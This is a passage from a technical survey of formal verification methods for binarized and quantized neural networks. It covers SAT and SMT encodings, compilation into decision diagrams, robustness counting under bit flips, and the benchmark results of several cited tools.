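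The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and worked on tables with 7 to 16 features, such as income and credit records. For ethnicity and gender, the SAT solver Kissat finished within eight hours on every dataset except German Credit, which has the most features. On that dataset, it failed to finish for most networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Kresse and colleagues do not directly compare these networks with conventional ones, because they could not reproduce the running times of the closest earlier method.

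Even here, counting takes the most solver time. On a dataset of incomes, adding gates to the earlier layers barely slowed the solver, but enlarging the output layer slowed it substantially, because the formula has to count and compare the ones in that layer. Some of the guarantees are also vacuous. When the numerical features of that dataset could change by four or five steps, the search returned a confidence level that no valid input reached.

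## Compiling binarized networks into decision diagrams and circuits (2019–2022)

A SAT solver begins a new search for every question, so checking a network at a thousand images takes a thousand searches. Counting the nearby inputs that change the label takes a much harder kind of search than finding out whether any does. Compilation instead rewrites the network once as a data structure that makes many questions quick to answer, though building it may take hours and fill the computer's memory. Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019), in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*, did this for small BNNs that recognise handwritten digits, and faster methods followed within two years.

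### The diagram of one neuron

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a graph that represents a Boolean function. Each internal node tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for each value. Every path tests the variables in the same fixed order and ends at a leaf marked 1 or 0, which is the value of the function. Merging nodes that represent the same function and removing nodes whose two edges lead to the same place keeps the graph small. For a given function and variable order, the reduced diagram is unique.

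With the order x₁, x₂, x₃, the example neuron y ⇔ (x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2) has four decision nodes:

| Node | Tests | True literals so far | If the variable is 1 | If the variable is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | 0 | go to B | go to C |
| B | x₂ | 1 | go to D | output 1 |
| C | x₂ | 0 | output 0 | go to D |
| D | x₃ | 1 | output 1 | output 0 |

Two paths reach node D, one where x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and one where they are both 0. In either case, exactly one of the literals x₁ and ¬x₂ is true, so the output depends only on x₃.

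*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to any binarized neuron. For n literals and a threshold of k, it arranges the nodes in a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. A true literal leads one row down and a false one leads one column to the right. A path outputs 1 if it leaves the grid at the bottom, after k true literals, and 0 if it leaves on the right, after too many false ones to reach k. The grid has k(n − k + 1) nodes, which is never more than nk. The example needs 4 nodes, and a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs 2,550. The order of the variables makes no difference here because every literal counts the same.

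### Questions that become cheap

Once the diagram exists, several questions take time polynomial in its size.

Equivalence is the simplest property to check. Two networks compiled with the same variable order compute the same function exactly when their diagrams are identical.

Counting starts at the leaves and moves up, computing for each node the share of inputs that lead from it to output 1. In the example this share is 1/2 at D, 3/4 at B (the average of 1/2 and 1) and 1/4 at C. It is therefore 1/2 at A, so the neuron outputs +1 for 4 of its 8 inputs. Counting the satisfying assignments of a CNF formula is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as SAT and probably much harder.

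Finding the smallest change that flips the label also takes one pass. Suppose the input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, which makes all three literals true. Reaching output 0 takes one flip from D or C, and two from B, where both x₂ and x₃ have to change. From A it takes two flips by either route. The neuron is therefore robust to any single bit flip at this input, but an attacker who can flip two bits can change its output.

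In this literature, an explanation, or prime implicant explanation, is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. For the same input, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 form an explanation because together they lead through A and B to output 1 without any test of x₃, and neither value is enough by itself. A program can find an explanation by freeing one input at a time and keeping it free if output 0 remains unreachable. Listing every explanation can take exponential time because there may be exponentially many.

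### Sentential decision diagrams

A sentential decision diagram (SDD) generalises the OBDD by branching on whole formulas instead of single variables. It splits the variables into two groups and writes the function as

(p₁ and s₁) or (p₂ and s₂) or … or (pₘ and sₘ)

The p's use only variables from one group and the s's only variables from the other, and exactly one of the p's is true for any input. The same kind of split then applies within each group, following a fixed tree. If the example neuron's groups are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}, there are three branches:

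- x₁ and ¬x₂ are both true, and the output is 1;
- exactly one of them is true, and the output is x₃;
- neither is true, and the output is 0.

An OBDD is the special case of an SDD in which one group is always a single variable. SDDs support the main queries that are efficient on OBDDs, including counting and equivalence, and they can be much smaller. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) proves this with a family of functions whose SDDs grow polynomially while their OBDDs grow exponentially under every variable order, but this doesn't mean every BNN has a small SDD.

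### Why a network is harder than its neurons

A neuron in the second layer counts the outputs of the first layer, so a diagram over the network's inputs may need a separate node for every combination of the first-layer neurons' counts. After the diagram has read 50 of 100 inputs, one neuron's count can have 51 values, two neurons' counts can have up to 2,601 combinations, and five neurons' counts up to 345 million. Many combinations never occur or lead to the same outputs, and the reduction rules remove the corresponding nodes, but they are not guaranteed to remove enough to keep the diagram small.

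No algorithm can compile every BNN into a decision diagram in polynomial time unless P = NP. Deciding whether a BNN ever returns +1 is NP-complete, but it is easy once the diagram is built, because a network that never returns +1 compiles to a single leaf marked 0.

The order of the variables matters too once several neurons interact. The function "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄, or …" with 20 such pairs needs only 40 decision nodes if the two variables in each pair are adjacent. If all the first members come before the second members, the diagram needs 2,097,150 nodes because it has to distinguish every combination of the first 20 values. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so compilers rely on rules of thumb.

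### Learning the diagram from questions

Shih and colleagues avoid working through the layers by treating the network almost as a black box. Their method follows an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols one by one. The learner uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on one input to get its output. An equivalence query checks whether the current diagram matches the network everywhere in a chosen region, using a SAT solver to search for an input on which the two differ, with both encoded as formulas. If the solver finds one, the learner uses it to add a node to the diagram. If none exists, the diagram is exact in that region.

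Membership queries show which partial inputs need different nodes. In the example neuron, when x₂ = x₃ = 0, the output is 1 if x₁ = 1 and 0 if x₁ = 0, so the diagram needs separate nodes for the two values of x₁. For each value of x₃, the output is the same whether x₁ = x₂ = 1 or x₁ = x₂ = 0, so these two partial inputs can share a node.

The number of queries this method needs depends on the final diagram rather than on the structure of the network. This is an advantage when a complicated network computes a simple function, because the diagram can then be small. But the number of queries grows quickly with the size of the diagram. Zhang and colleagues give it as n equivalence queries and 6n² + n·log(m) membership queries for a diagram with n nodes and m variables. A diagram of 1,000 nodes therefore takes 1,000 calls to the SAT solver and about six million runs of the network.

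According to the same comparison, the largest case was a network with 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 2 labels. Compiling it for all inputs within six bit flips of a given image took 403 seconds. That region contains about 83 million of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. With the finished diagram, Shih and colleagues could count the counterexamples in a region, compute their probability and identify their shared features.

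### Compiling neuron by neuron

In 2020 the same three researchers and another colleague began compiling each neuron and then combining the results into an SDD for the whole network. Their algorithm for a single neuron is pseudo-polynomial, meaning its running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the weights rather than in the number of digits needed to write them.

If a diagram keeps a node for every partial sum, its size depends on how many different sums the weights can produce. With weights of ±1, ten inputs can produce only 11 different sums, while the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 can produce 1,024. The diagram is therefore small when the weights are small integers. It can become very large when they are large or real-valued, although some nodes may merge.

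They used the compiled networks to measure expected robustness, the average number of bit flips needed to change the output. For the example neuron, two of the eight inputs need two flips and the other six need one, so the average is 1.25. In a case study on handwritten digits, two networks trained on the same data had very high accuracy but differed greatly in robustness. The compiled form gives the exact average over every possible input, whereas tests on a sample of images could suggest such a difference but not give that exact average. Most possible inputs look nothing like a digit, though, so a high average doesn't guarantee robustness on real images.

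### Block by block within a small region

BDD4BNN, the tool of Zhang and colleagues, uses the network's structure from the start. It first compiles the region to be checked. One kind of region contains every input within r bit flips of a given input, and this is just another counting rule. For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and r = 2, at least three bits must keep their values:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + ¬x₄ + ¬x₅ ≥ 3

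The other kind of region fixes most of the inputs and lets a chosen set take any values.

The tool then goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. It compiles each neuron's counting rule and links it to a variable for the neuron's output.
2. It joins the neurons of the layer in pairs, then joins the pairs, and so on. This was about twice as fast as adding them one by one.
3. It works out which output patterns the layer can produce within the region, and considers only these patterns in the next layer.
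4. It joins the layer's diagram to that of the earlier layers and eliminates the variables between them.

The tool builds one diagram per label, representing the inputs in the region that receive that label. When the radius grows by one, the tool can compile just the newly added inputs and merge them with the old diagrams.

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 networks on MNIST images, most of them shrunk and all reduced to black and white, with a limit of eight hours on one processor core and 128 GB of memory. They tried to compile five networks for all possible inputs:

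| Inputs, hidden neurons per layer, labels | Accuracy | Possible inputs | Time | Diagram nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 20, 10 | 12.2% | 512 | about 0 s | 288 |
| 16, 32, 10 | 28.6% | 65,536 | 0.78 s | 18,864 |
| 16, 64, 32, 10 | 25.1% | 65,536 | 28 s | 17,636 |
| 36, 15, 10, 10 | 27.1% | 69 billion | 10,925 s | 153 million |
| 64, 10, 10 | 49.2% | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | timeout | – |

None of the four networks that the tool compiled completely is useful as a classifier, since random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. Increasing the number of inputs from 16 to 36 multiplied the number of nodes by more than 8,000.

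Restricting the region makes much larger networks feasible. The next table gives average times over ten images, one per digit.

| Inputs, hidden neurons per layer, labels | Accuracy | 2 flips | 4 flips | 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 10, 10 | 49.2% | 0.01 s | 0.11 s | 2.9 s |
| 100, 100, 10 | 75.2% | 0.65 s | 653 s | out of memory |
| 100, 50, 20, 10 | 71.1% | 0.14 s | 45 s | 12,491 s (1 timeout) |
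| 784, 30, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 88.2% | 5.5 s | 6.6 s | 238 s |
| 784, 50, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 87.0% | 12.4 s | 16.9 s | 11,058 s (1 timeout) |

For the 784-input network with 30 neurons in its first layer, the diagrams for six flips averaged 2.9 million nodes. Across the eight larger networks, the tool finished every case with up to four flips, 75 of 80 with five, and 48 of 80 with six.

The number of neurons per layer mattered more than the number of layers or inputs. This fits the argument about combinations of counts, since a wider layer produces more combinations. The 784-input networks may also benefit because flipping a few of a neuron's many inputs rarely changes its output, leaving fewer patterns for the later layers.

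### What the diagrams revealed

For the 784-input network with 30 neurons in its first layer, eight of the ten images kept their correct label under every change of up to six pixels. The image of a 5 was already misclassified. The image of a 1 was classified correctly, but flipping a single pixel could change its label. A SAT solver can find one such counterexample, but the diagrams also establish that every misclassified input within two flips of this image is labeled 2, which is useful where some mistakes are much worse than others.

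Zhang and colleagues also looked for explanations in the other 784-input network. They let the top row of an image of a 1 vary freely, which allows 2²⁸ (about 268 million) images, and found minimal sets of pixels in that row that force the label 2 or 5. They also extracted essential features, the pixel values shared by all inputs in a region with a given label. These are necessary for the label within that region, whereas a prime implicant explanation is sufficient.

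The average counts need more caution because an input is a counterexample whenever the network's label for it differs from the true one. In the network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, 36.7 per cent of the inputs within four flips were counterexamples, but this network misclassified four of the ten images before any pixel changed. Much of that percentage therefore reflects poor accuracy rather than sensitivity to small changes.

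One entry also appears to be wrong. For a network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, the share of counterexamples is listed as 97.1 per cent at four flips, up from 25.7 per cent at three. But in the paper's table of safe distances, four of the ten images have a share of at most 3 per cent at four flips, so the average could not be near 97 per cent.

### Approximate counts and plain loops

Zhang and colleagues compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ, the tool from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. NPAQ estimates the number of counterexamples by dividing the formula's solutions into small groups with random hash functions and counting the solutions in one group. It was set to come within a factor of 1.8 of the true number at least 80 per cent of the time.

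BDD4BNN gave exact counts and was between 5 and 1,340 times faster than NPAQ. It solved all 120 cases, and NPAQ solved 115. 89 of NPAQ's estimates (77 per cent) were within the permitted range. Zhang and colleagues present this as a failure to reach the promised 80 per cent, but with only 115 cases, a shortfall of three percentage points could easily be chance.

Neither tool is an obvious choice for the smaller regions, because a program could run the network on every input instead. BDD4BNN's 1,340-fold speedup over NPAQ comes from a network with 100 input bits and a region that allows up to two bit flips. That region contains only 5,051 inputs, each requiring about 6,200 additions. At a billion additions a second, running all of them would take about 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for BDD4BNN and 188 for NPAQ.

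The same calculation can be made for the other cases:

| Network and region | Inputs in the region | Loop (estimate) | BDD4BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 4 flips | 4.1 million | 45 s | 653 s |
| Same network, 6 flips | 1.3 billion | 3.9 hours | out of memory |
| 784 inputs, 30 neurons in first layer, 4 flips | 15.7 billion | 5.5 days | 6.6 s |
| Same network, 6 flips | 320 trillion | about 300 years | 238 s |

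The diagrams clearly help with counting on the 784-input networks but offer little on the 100-input ones, where they can still be worth building for other purposes, such as explanations. BDD4BNN spent most of its time building the diagrams, and the analysis afterwards usually took less than ten seconds.

A user who only wants to know whether one image is robust has less reason to compile. A SAT solver can stop at the first counterexample, while a compiler has to represent every input in the region. A diagram for one image's region also gives no information about another image unless their regions overlap, so the advantage of compiling only once applies to repeated questions about the same region.

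### Later work

Later versions of the method were faster, but the networks were no larger. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extended BDD4BNN to several processor cores and added Fashion-MNIST to the tests. Running the diagram operations or compiling the blocks in parallel helped, but building the diagram of the whole network in parallel did not. The largest networks still had 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, as in 2021.

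Narodytska's undated slides, *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, give rough limits of 200,000 parameters for SAT-based robustness checks with very small input changes, 51,000 for approximate counting and 10,000 for compilation. BDD4BNN exceeded the compilation limit with a network of about 47,000 weights, but only by restricting the input region to a few bit flips.

The simple grid does not work for single neurons with real-valued weights. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) builds diagrams for these neurons with boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak rules into a strong one. Better diagrams for single neurons would help with networks that have binary activations but non-binary weights, although the diagrams would still grow when neurons are combined.

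Work has also continued on counting without diagrams. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, the 2025 work behind CryptoMiniSat-BNN, produces checkable certificates for both robustness proofs and approximate counts. The best earlier approach could fully certify only 4 per cent of the counting questions. The counts are still estimates with a stated error, and a certificate shows only that an estimate meets its guarantee.

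## Bit-vector and fixed-point encodings of integer networks (2020–2026)

Nearly all the methods described so far work because a binarized neuron only counts. Integer networks on phones and microcontrollers usually store 4 or 8 bits per value, and their neurons multiply, add, round and clamp. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner presented what they call the first complete method for verifying such networks. It encodes each neuron in the SMT theory of bit-vectors.

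### Why a count is not enough

A binarized input moves the sum up or down by 1, and all inputs count equally. In the running neuron 2a − b, where a and b are 4-bit numbers, the bits have different weights:

2a − b = 16a₃ + 8a₂ + 4a₁ + 2a₀ − 8b₃ − 4b₂ − 2b₁ − b₀

The number of 1s among these eight bits does not determine the sum. A 4-bit output is also harder to describe than a binarized one, which switches once, at the threshold, as the sum grows. The lowest bit of a 4-bit output switches repeatedly because it is 1 for the outputs 1, 3, 5 and 7.

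### The running neuron in seven bits

Whoever writes a bit-vector formula has to choose a width for every intermediate result. The sum 2a − b lies between −15 and 30. Six bits in two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, cover −32 to 31, so the sum fits. To divide by 4 and round to the nearest integer, the formula adds 2 and shifts the result right by two places, which drops the two lowest bits. Negative results then become 0:

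t = 2a − b

u = (t + 2) >> 2

y = 0 if u < 0, and u otherwise

The upper clamp at 15 never acts, since u is at most 8.

| a | b | t | t + 2 | In seven bits | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 0001101 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | −5 | −3 | 1111101 | −1 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 30 | 32 | 0100000 | 8 | 8 |

The seventh bit is needed for the last row. In six bits, 32 wraps round to −32, the shift gives −8, and the clamp turns this into 0. A six-bit formula would be correct for the other 255 inputs, but a = 15, b = 0 is the only input with an output of 8, so the solver would wrongly conclude that the output never exceeds 7.

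Giacobbe and colleagues rule out such errors by giving every sum enough bits for the worst case. The product of two B-bit numbers takes up to 2B bits, and adding k products takes about log₂ k more, so the neuron in the running example needs 9 bits.

Unlike the running neuron, their networks drop the fraction without first adding half a step, and they add the bias after the shift. The paper describes this rounding as "towards zero", but the shift in its formula rounds down. If the sum is −5 and the bias is 2, dividing by 4 and rounding towards zero gives −1 + 2 = 1, while the shift gives −2 + 2 = 0.

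### What bit-blasting produces

When a bit-vector solver such as Boolector bit-blasts these operations, doubling a and shifting the result add no gates, because they only change which wire stands for which bit. The circuit subtracts b by inverting b's bits and adding them, along with an extra 1.

An adder works column by column, like addition on paper. In each column, a full adder takes two bits and a carry and produces a sum bit and a new carry. The new carry is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1. This counting rule is the same kind as in the three-input binarized neuron y ⇔ (x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2), and it also takes six clauses. The sum bit is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, which takes eight more. Seven columns need at most 98 clauses, adding 2 needs about 32, and the clamp needs 12, so the neuron in the running example becomes roughly 140 clauses before simplification.

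Other weights require multiplication. A circuit multiplies x by a weight by adding one shifted copy of x for every 1 in the weight's binary form. For example, it computes 6x as 4x + 2x. An 8-bit weight can therefore take up to seven additions. The next table gives the estimated number of clauses for one neuron if every weight needs the maximum number of additions.

| Inputs to the neuron | 4-bit values and weights | 8-bit values and weights |
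|---|---|---|
| 64 | 23,000 | 70,000 |
| 784 | 329,000 | 900,000 |

Doubling the bit width roughly triples the size of the formula, which also grows slightly faster than the number of inputs. Size alone doesn't explain why multi-bit networks are harder to verify, because encodings of binarized networks can also be large. A sequential counter for a binarized neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392 has about 1.2 million clauses.

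Another reason is that adders make it hard for a solver to draw conclusions from partial information. Suppose the solver has set only the top bits of a and b in the running neuron, so that a is at least 8 and b at most 7. The sum is at least 9, so the output is at least 2. Propagation through the circuit establishes that the sum is not negative, but it cannot record "at least 2", because outputs from 2 to 8 leave all four output bits undecided. The solver has to set more bits and find this bound by search. A sequential counter can record the bound directly because it has a separate variable for "at least 2".

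### Adding in a tree

Integer hardware usually adds products one at a time to a running total, and the obvious encoding does the same. With 784 inputs, the first product passes through 783 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum in half, split each half again, and so on. Every product then passes through about ten additions, and the result is the same as long as nothing overflows. They report that this helps the solver but don't explain why. It probably helps because a change in one input affects fewer intermediate sums.

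Giacobbe and colleagues tested both layouts on an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. The paper's count of 890 neurons includes the inputs, so only 106 of them compute anything. They trained the network in floating point, reached 94.7 per cent accuracy, and then quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. The input pixels always kept 8 bits. The questions covered 300 test images and allowed changes of up to 1 for the first 200 and up to 2 for the rest. Each question had a 16-hour limit, and 14 ran in parallel on a machine with 64 GB of memory.

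| | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 73.4% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 95.5% |
| Boolector, one at a time | 3 h 25 min | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Boolector, tree | 18 min | 1 h 29 min | 3 h 41 min | 5 h 34 min | 8 h 58 min |

The times are medians. The accuracies are for the 244 images, out of 300, on which every method in the paper's comparison finished. Three other solvers failed with both layouts even at 6 bits. Z3 and Yices2 ran out of time, and CVC4 ran out of memory.

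The tree made Boolector 11 times faster at 6 bits and made it feasible to verify the wider networks. The paper describes the running time as roughly doubling with each extra bit, but the median grew almost fivefold from 6 to 7 bits and by a factor of about 1.5 per bit from 8 bits onwards. The 18-minute result also belongs to a network that misclassifies more than a quarter of its images, so the 89 minutes at 7 bits are a fairer measure of how long it takes to verify a usable classifier. Some instances may also have gone unsolved. The text states that the tree encoding settled every instance, but a table caption describes the 244 images as those that finished at all bit widths within the limit.

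The method reached its limit on a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and 98.56 per cent accuracy. Boolector proved 99 per cent of the tested images robust at 6 bits, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes, but every query timed out at 7 bits.

The encoding also handles properties that involve more than one input. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, then put two copies of it into one formula, with inputs describing two students who differed only in gender. They raised the permitted gap between the two predictions until the formula became unsatisfiable, which proved a limit on the effect of gender.

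They also found that a network can gain or lose robustness as the number of bits increases, so proving it robust at one bit width does not prove it robust at another.

### A shared definition of fixed-point arithmetic

In a bit-vector formula, the pattern 0001011 is the integer 11. The encoder has to specify by hand that it represents 2.75 in the neuron in the running example, and that the hardware rounds up and clamps. Tools did this in different ways, which made them hard to compare. *An SMT theory of fixed-point arithmetic* (Baranowski, He and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard language for fixed-point formulas with a precise mathematical meaning.

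A type in this theory specifies the total number of bits and how many of them come after the binary point. With two fractional bits, the integer n stands for n/4. Multiplication and division take a rounding mode, up or down. Addition and subtraction need no rounding, since the sum or difference of two multiples of 1/4 is also a multiple of 1/4. All four operations take an overflow mode, which either wraps the result around or clamps it (saturation).

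The definition also specifies that rounding comes before overflow handling. Take an unsigned format with three bits, two of them fractional, whose largest value is 1.75. Rounding 1.875 up gives 2, which wraps around to 0. If overflow were handled first, 1.875 would stay unchanged because it is below 2, and rounding would then give 2, which is outside the format.

Such rules affect neural networks because addition under saturation is not associative, as Baranowski and colleagues point out, so the order of the terms can change the sum. In a signed 4-bit format with values from −8 to 7, 7 + 5 saturates at 7, and subtracting 6 leaves 1. Computing 5 − 6 first gives −1, and the total is 6. The tree layout would therefore be wrong for a chip whose running total saturates.

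The theory does not match quantized neurons perfectly. It rounds each product to the format of its operands, while a typical integer network adds the exact products and rounds only once. With two fractional bits and rounding down, 0.5 × 0.25 becomes 0, so the sum of two such products is also 0, although the exact sum of 0.25 fits the format. An encoder can avoid this by converting the numbers to a wider format first. The theory also lacks rounding to the nearest value, so an encoder has to add half a step before rounding down.

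Baranowski and colleagues wrote two translations for formulas in the theory. One produces bit-vectors, and the other produces formulas over the real numbers, in which rounding becomes a conversion to an integer and wrapping becomes a remainder. To compare them, the team converted 218 floating-point problems from a solver competition to fixed-point and ran each under the four combinations of rounding and overflow, with a limit of 1,200 seconds. The bit-vector translation usually led to fewer timeouts and crashes. Its advantage was clearest for wrapping, which requires almost no work from a bit-vector solver because it just discards the top bits. Saturation was somewhat easier over the real numbers. Neither the solvers nor the two translations contradicted each other.

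The theory makes it easier to write a correct formula and try it on several solvers, but it doesn't make solving faster. The paper includes a case study on quantized networks. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić later wrote that it could handle only networks of limited size because the solvers were prototypes.

### Shortening the formula in advance

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, kept the tree layout but removed unnecessary parts of the formula before passing it to Boolector. Their method first computes a range for every neuron, a calculation that Lechner and colleagues later built into training. The ranges include every value that can occur, so simplifications based on them are safe. They also proved that bit-precise verification is PSPACE-hard.

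A clamp checks whether a value is below a lower limit and whether it is above an upper limit, and the value's range determines which of these checks the formula needs. For the neuron in the running example, the value before the clamp lies between −4 and 8 over all 256 inputs, so the formula needs only the lower-limit check. If a and b may each differ by at most 1 from a = 7, b = 3, the value lies between 2 and 4, and the formula needs neither check. If the range is entirely negative, the neuron's output is always 0.

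The paper's list of these cases contains a misprint. It removes the clamp whenever the upper end of the range is at least 0 and the lower end is at most the upper limit. The range from −4 to 8 meets that condition, but without the clamp the neuron in the running example would output −1 at a = 2, b = 9. The clamp is unnecessary only if the lower end is at least 0 and the upper end is at most the upper limit.

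The same ranges determine how many bits each sum needs. For values between lb and ub, Henzinger and colleagues use

bits = 1 + log₂(max(|lb|, |ub|) + 1)

rounded up to a whole number. This gives 6 for the range from −15 to 30, and 7 once the formula has added 2. The worst-case rule they compare it with, 2k + log₂ n + 1 for n inputs of k bits, gives 10. For a 6-bit neuron with 784 inputs, the worst-case rule gives 23.

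Their third simplification shares multiplications. Each neuron sends its value x to every neuron in the next layer, multiplied by the weight of that connection. If the formula already contains 3x, another weight of 3 can reuse it, −3 needs only a change of sign, and 6 and 12 need only bit shifts. The method sorts the weights by size and looks for such a shortcut before adding a new multiplication. Repeats are common because 6-bit weights have at most 64 possible values and each input pixel in their network has 64 outgoing connections.

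Cheng and colleagues had shared partial sums between binarized neurons that had the same weights for many inputs. This works less well when weights have several bits. If 6-bit weights were spread evenly over their possible values, two neurons with 784 inputs would have the same weight for only about 12 of them.

### What each simplification was worth

The test network had 52,650 parameters and the same layers as the MNIST classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues. Henzinger and colleagues trained it with 6-bit arithmetic from the start, once on MNIST and once on Fashion-MNIST. They ran the older encoding in Boolector with two SAT solvers, Lingeling and the newer CaDiCaL. The improved encoding used CaDiCaL.

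| Dataset | Largest change | Questions | Older encoding, Lingeling | Older encoding, CaDiCaL | Improved encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| MNIST | 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| MNIST | 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| MNIST | 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 87 | 2 | 44 | 76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 90 | 0 | 7 | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 43 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

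The last three columns count the questions that the solver answered, with either a proof or a counterexample. The paper omits the time limit, so the totals are hard to compare with other results.

On MNIST, the median time per answered question fell from 8,803 with Lingeling to 2,798 with CaDiCaL and to 5 with the improved encoding. The paper gives no unit, but it must be seconds, because the improved method took 7.9 hours for 318 answers, or 89 seconds each, and the reported mean is 90. The claimed speedup of three orders of magnitude includes a factor of three from changing the SAT solver. Compared with the older encoding run with CaDiCaL, the improved method's median time was 560 times shorter and its mean time 44 times shorter. These ratios probably understate the gain, because the improved method's times include many harder questions that the older encoding never answered.

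Henzinger and colleagues then turned the techniques off one at a time and repeated the MNIST tests.

| Version | Answered, of 391 | Total time for answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 h |
| No shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| No reduced bit widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| No simplified clamps | 88 | 83.2 h |
| No ranges | 107 | 126.0 h |

Almost all of the improvement comes from simplifying the clamps. Sharing multiplications added only two answered questions, and reducing the bit widths added three. Without simplified clamps, these two techniques may reduce the number of questions answered. The version without simplified clamps answered 88, while the older encoding with CaDiCaL, which uses none of the new techniques, answered 115.

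The reason may be that Boolector first runs a quick local search, which changes values step by step to look for a solution, and resorts to bit-blasting only if that fails. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that shared products and narrower variables make the final circuit smaller but tie the variables together more closely, which hinders the local search. Removing a neuron's clamp helps in a different way, because the neuron becomes a shifted sum and the solver no longer has to consider separate cases for it. Narodytska and colleagues had used the same effect in binarized networks when they trained neurons to have constant outputs.

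The benefit shrinks as the permitted change grows, because wider input ranges leave more clamps in place. This fits the MNIST results, where the share of answered questions falls from 100 per cent at a change of 1 to 56 per cent at a change of 4.

### Negative numbers and C programs

*Neural Model Checking* (2024) adapted the encoding to Bitwuzla and reports that negative numbers slowed the solver significantly. It therefore rearranges each sum. Since the clamp keeps every hidden value at or above zero, the formula can add up the products with positive weights, add up the others using the absolute values of their weights, and subtract the second total from the first. This leaves only one subtraction, as in 2a − b. A plausible explanation for the slowdown is that small negative numbers contain many 1s in two's complement. In 12 bits, 3 has two 1s and −3 has eleven, so a simple multiplier needs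 far more additions for −3.

*QNNVerifier* (2021) describes a tool that starts from a network's C code instead of a list of weights. It passes the code to ESBMC, a verifier for ordinary software, which translates it for an SMT solver. The user can write the property in C and choose any fixed-point precision, but the whole network must use the same one. The tool replaces curved activation functions with look-up tables so that the solver doesn't have to handle operations such as exponentials.

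### Counting with a few bits

Another encoding of multi-bit values reduces a neuron's computation to counting again. In *Formal verification for quantized neural networks*, Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó (2023) write each value as a row of Boolean variables that mean "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on, so the value equals the number of true variables.

They allow only the weights −1, 0 and 1, but the running neuron illustrates the idea if the variables for a count twice. Each input becomes 15 variables. Let L be twice the number of true variables for a, plus the number of false variables for b, which makes L = 2a + 15 − b. The rounded output is at least m exactly when 2a − b ≥ 4m − 2, so

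(output is at least m) ⇔ L ≥ 4m + 13

For a = 7 and b = 3, L is 26. This reaches the thresholds 17, 21 and 25 but not 29, so the output is 3. The thresholds now account for rounding, and the clamp at zero needs no constraint, because an output that is not "at least 1" is 0. The solver can also use partial information again. If a is at least 8 and b is at most 7, L is at least 24, so the solver can immediately set "output is at least 2" to true.

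The number of variables doubles with every added bit, so the method suits only very low precision. An 8-bit value needs 255 variables, and a neuron with 784 such inputs would require up to 255 constraints with almost 200,000 literals each. Kovásznai and colleagues tested a setting they call 2-bit, in which each activation has five possible values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Kovásznai and colleagues tested a network with layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons that classified 91 per cent of MNIST correctly. They took 20 correctly classified images, allowed changes of up to 1, 3 or 5, and set a limit of 1,200 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor. Their best solver, MiniCARD, handles counting constraints without translating them into clauses. It found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out. The experiment therefore didn't prove robustness in any case, and it suggests that the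 network was extremely fragile. They call the results preliminary.

In *Adding Cardinality Constraint Support to CryptoMiniSat for Analysing Neural Networks*, Palanek and Kovásznai describe MiniCARD as outdated but typically still faster than its rivals on large numbers of counting constraints. They added support for these constraints to the more modern CryptoMiniSat, on which the certified solver of Yang and colleagues also builds.

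### How large a network the solvers can handle

For fully connected networks, the results of Henzinger and colleagues best show what a bit-vector solver can do when one formula encodes the whole network. For a 6-bit network with about 50,000 weights and 106 computing neurons, the solver decides nearly every query about very small changes to an MNIST image, usually within seconds. It leaves many queries undecided when the changes are four times as large or the images show clothing. The convolutional network, with 2,238 neurons, is larger, but the evidence for it is limited to 6 bits and the older encoding, which took hours per image.

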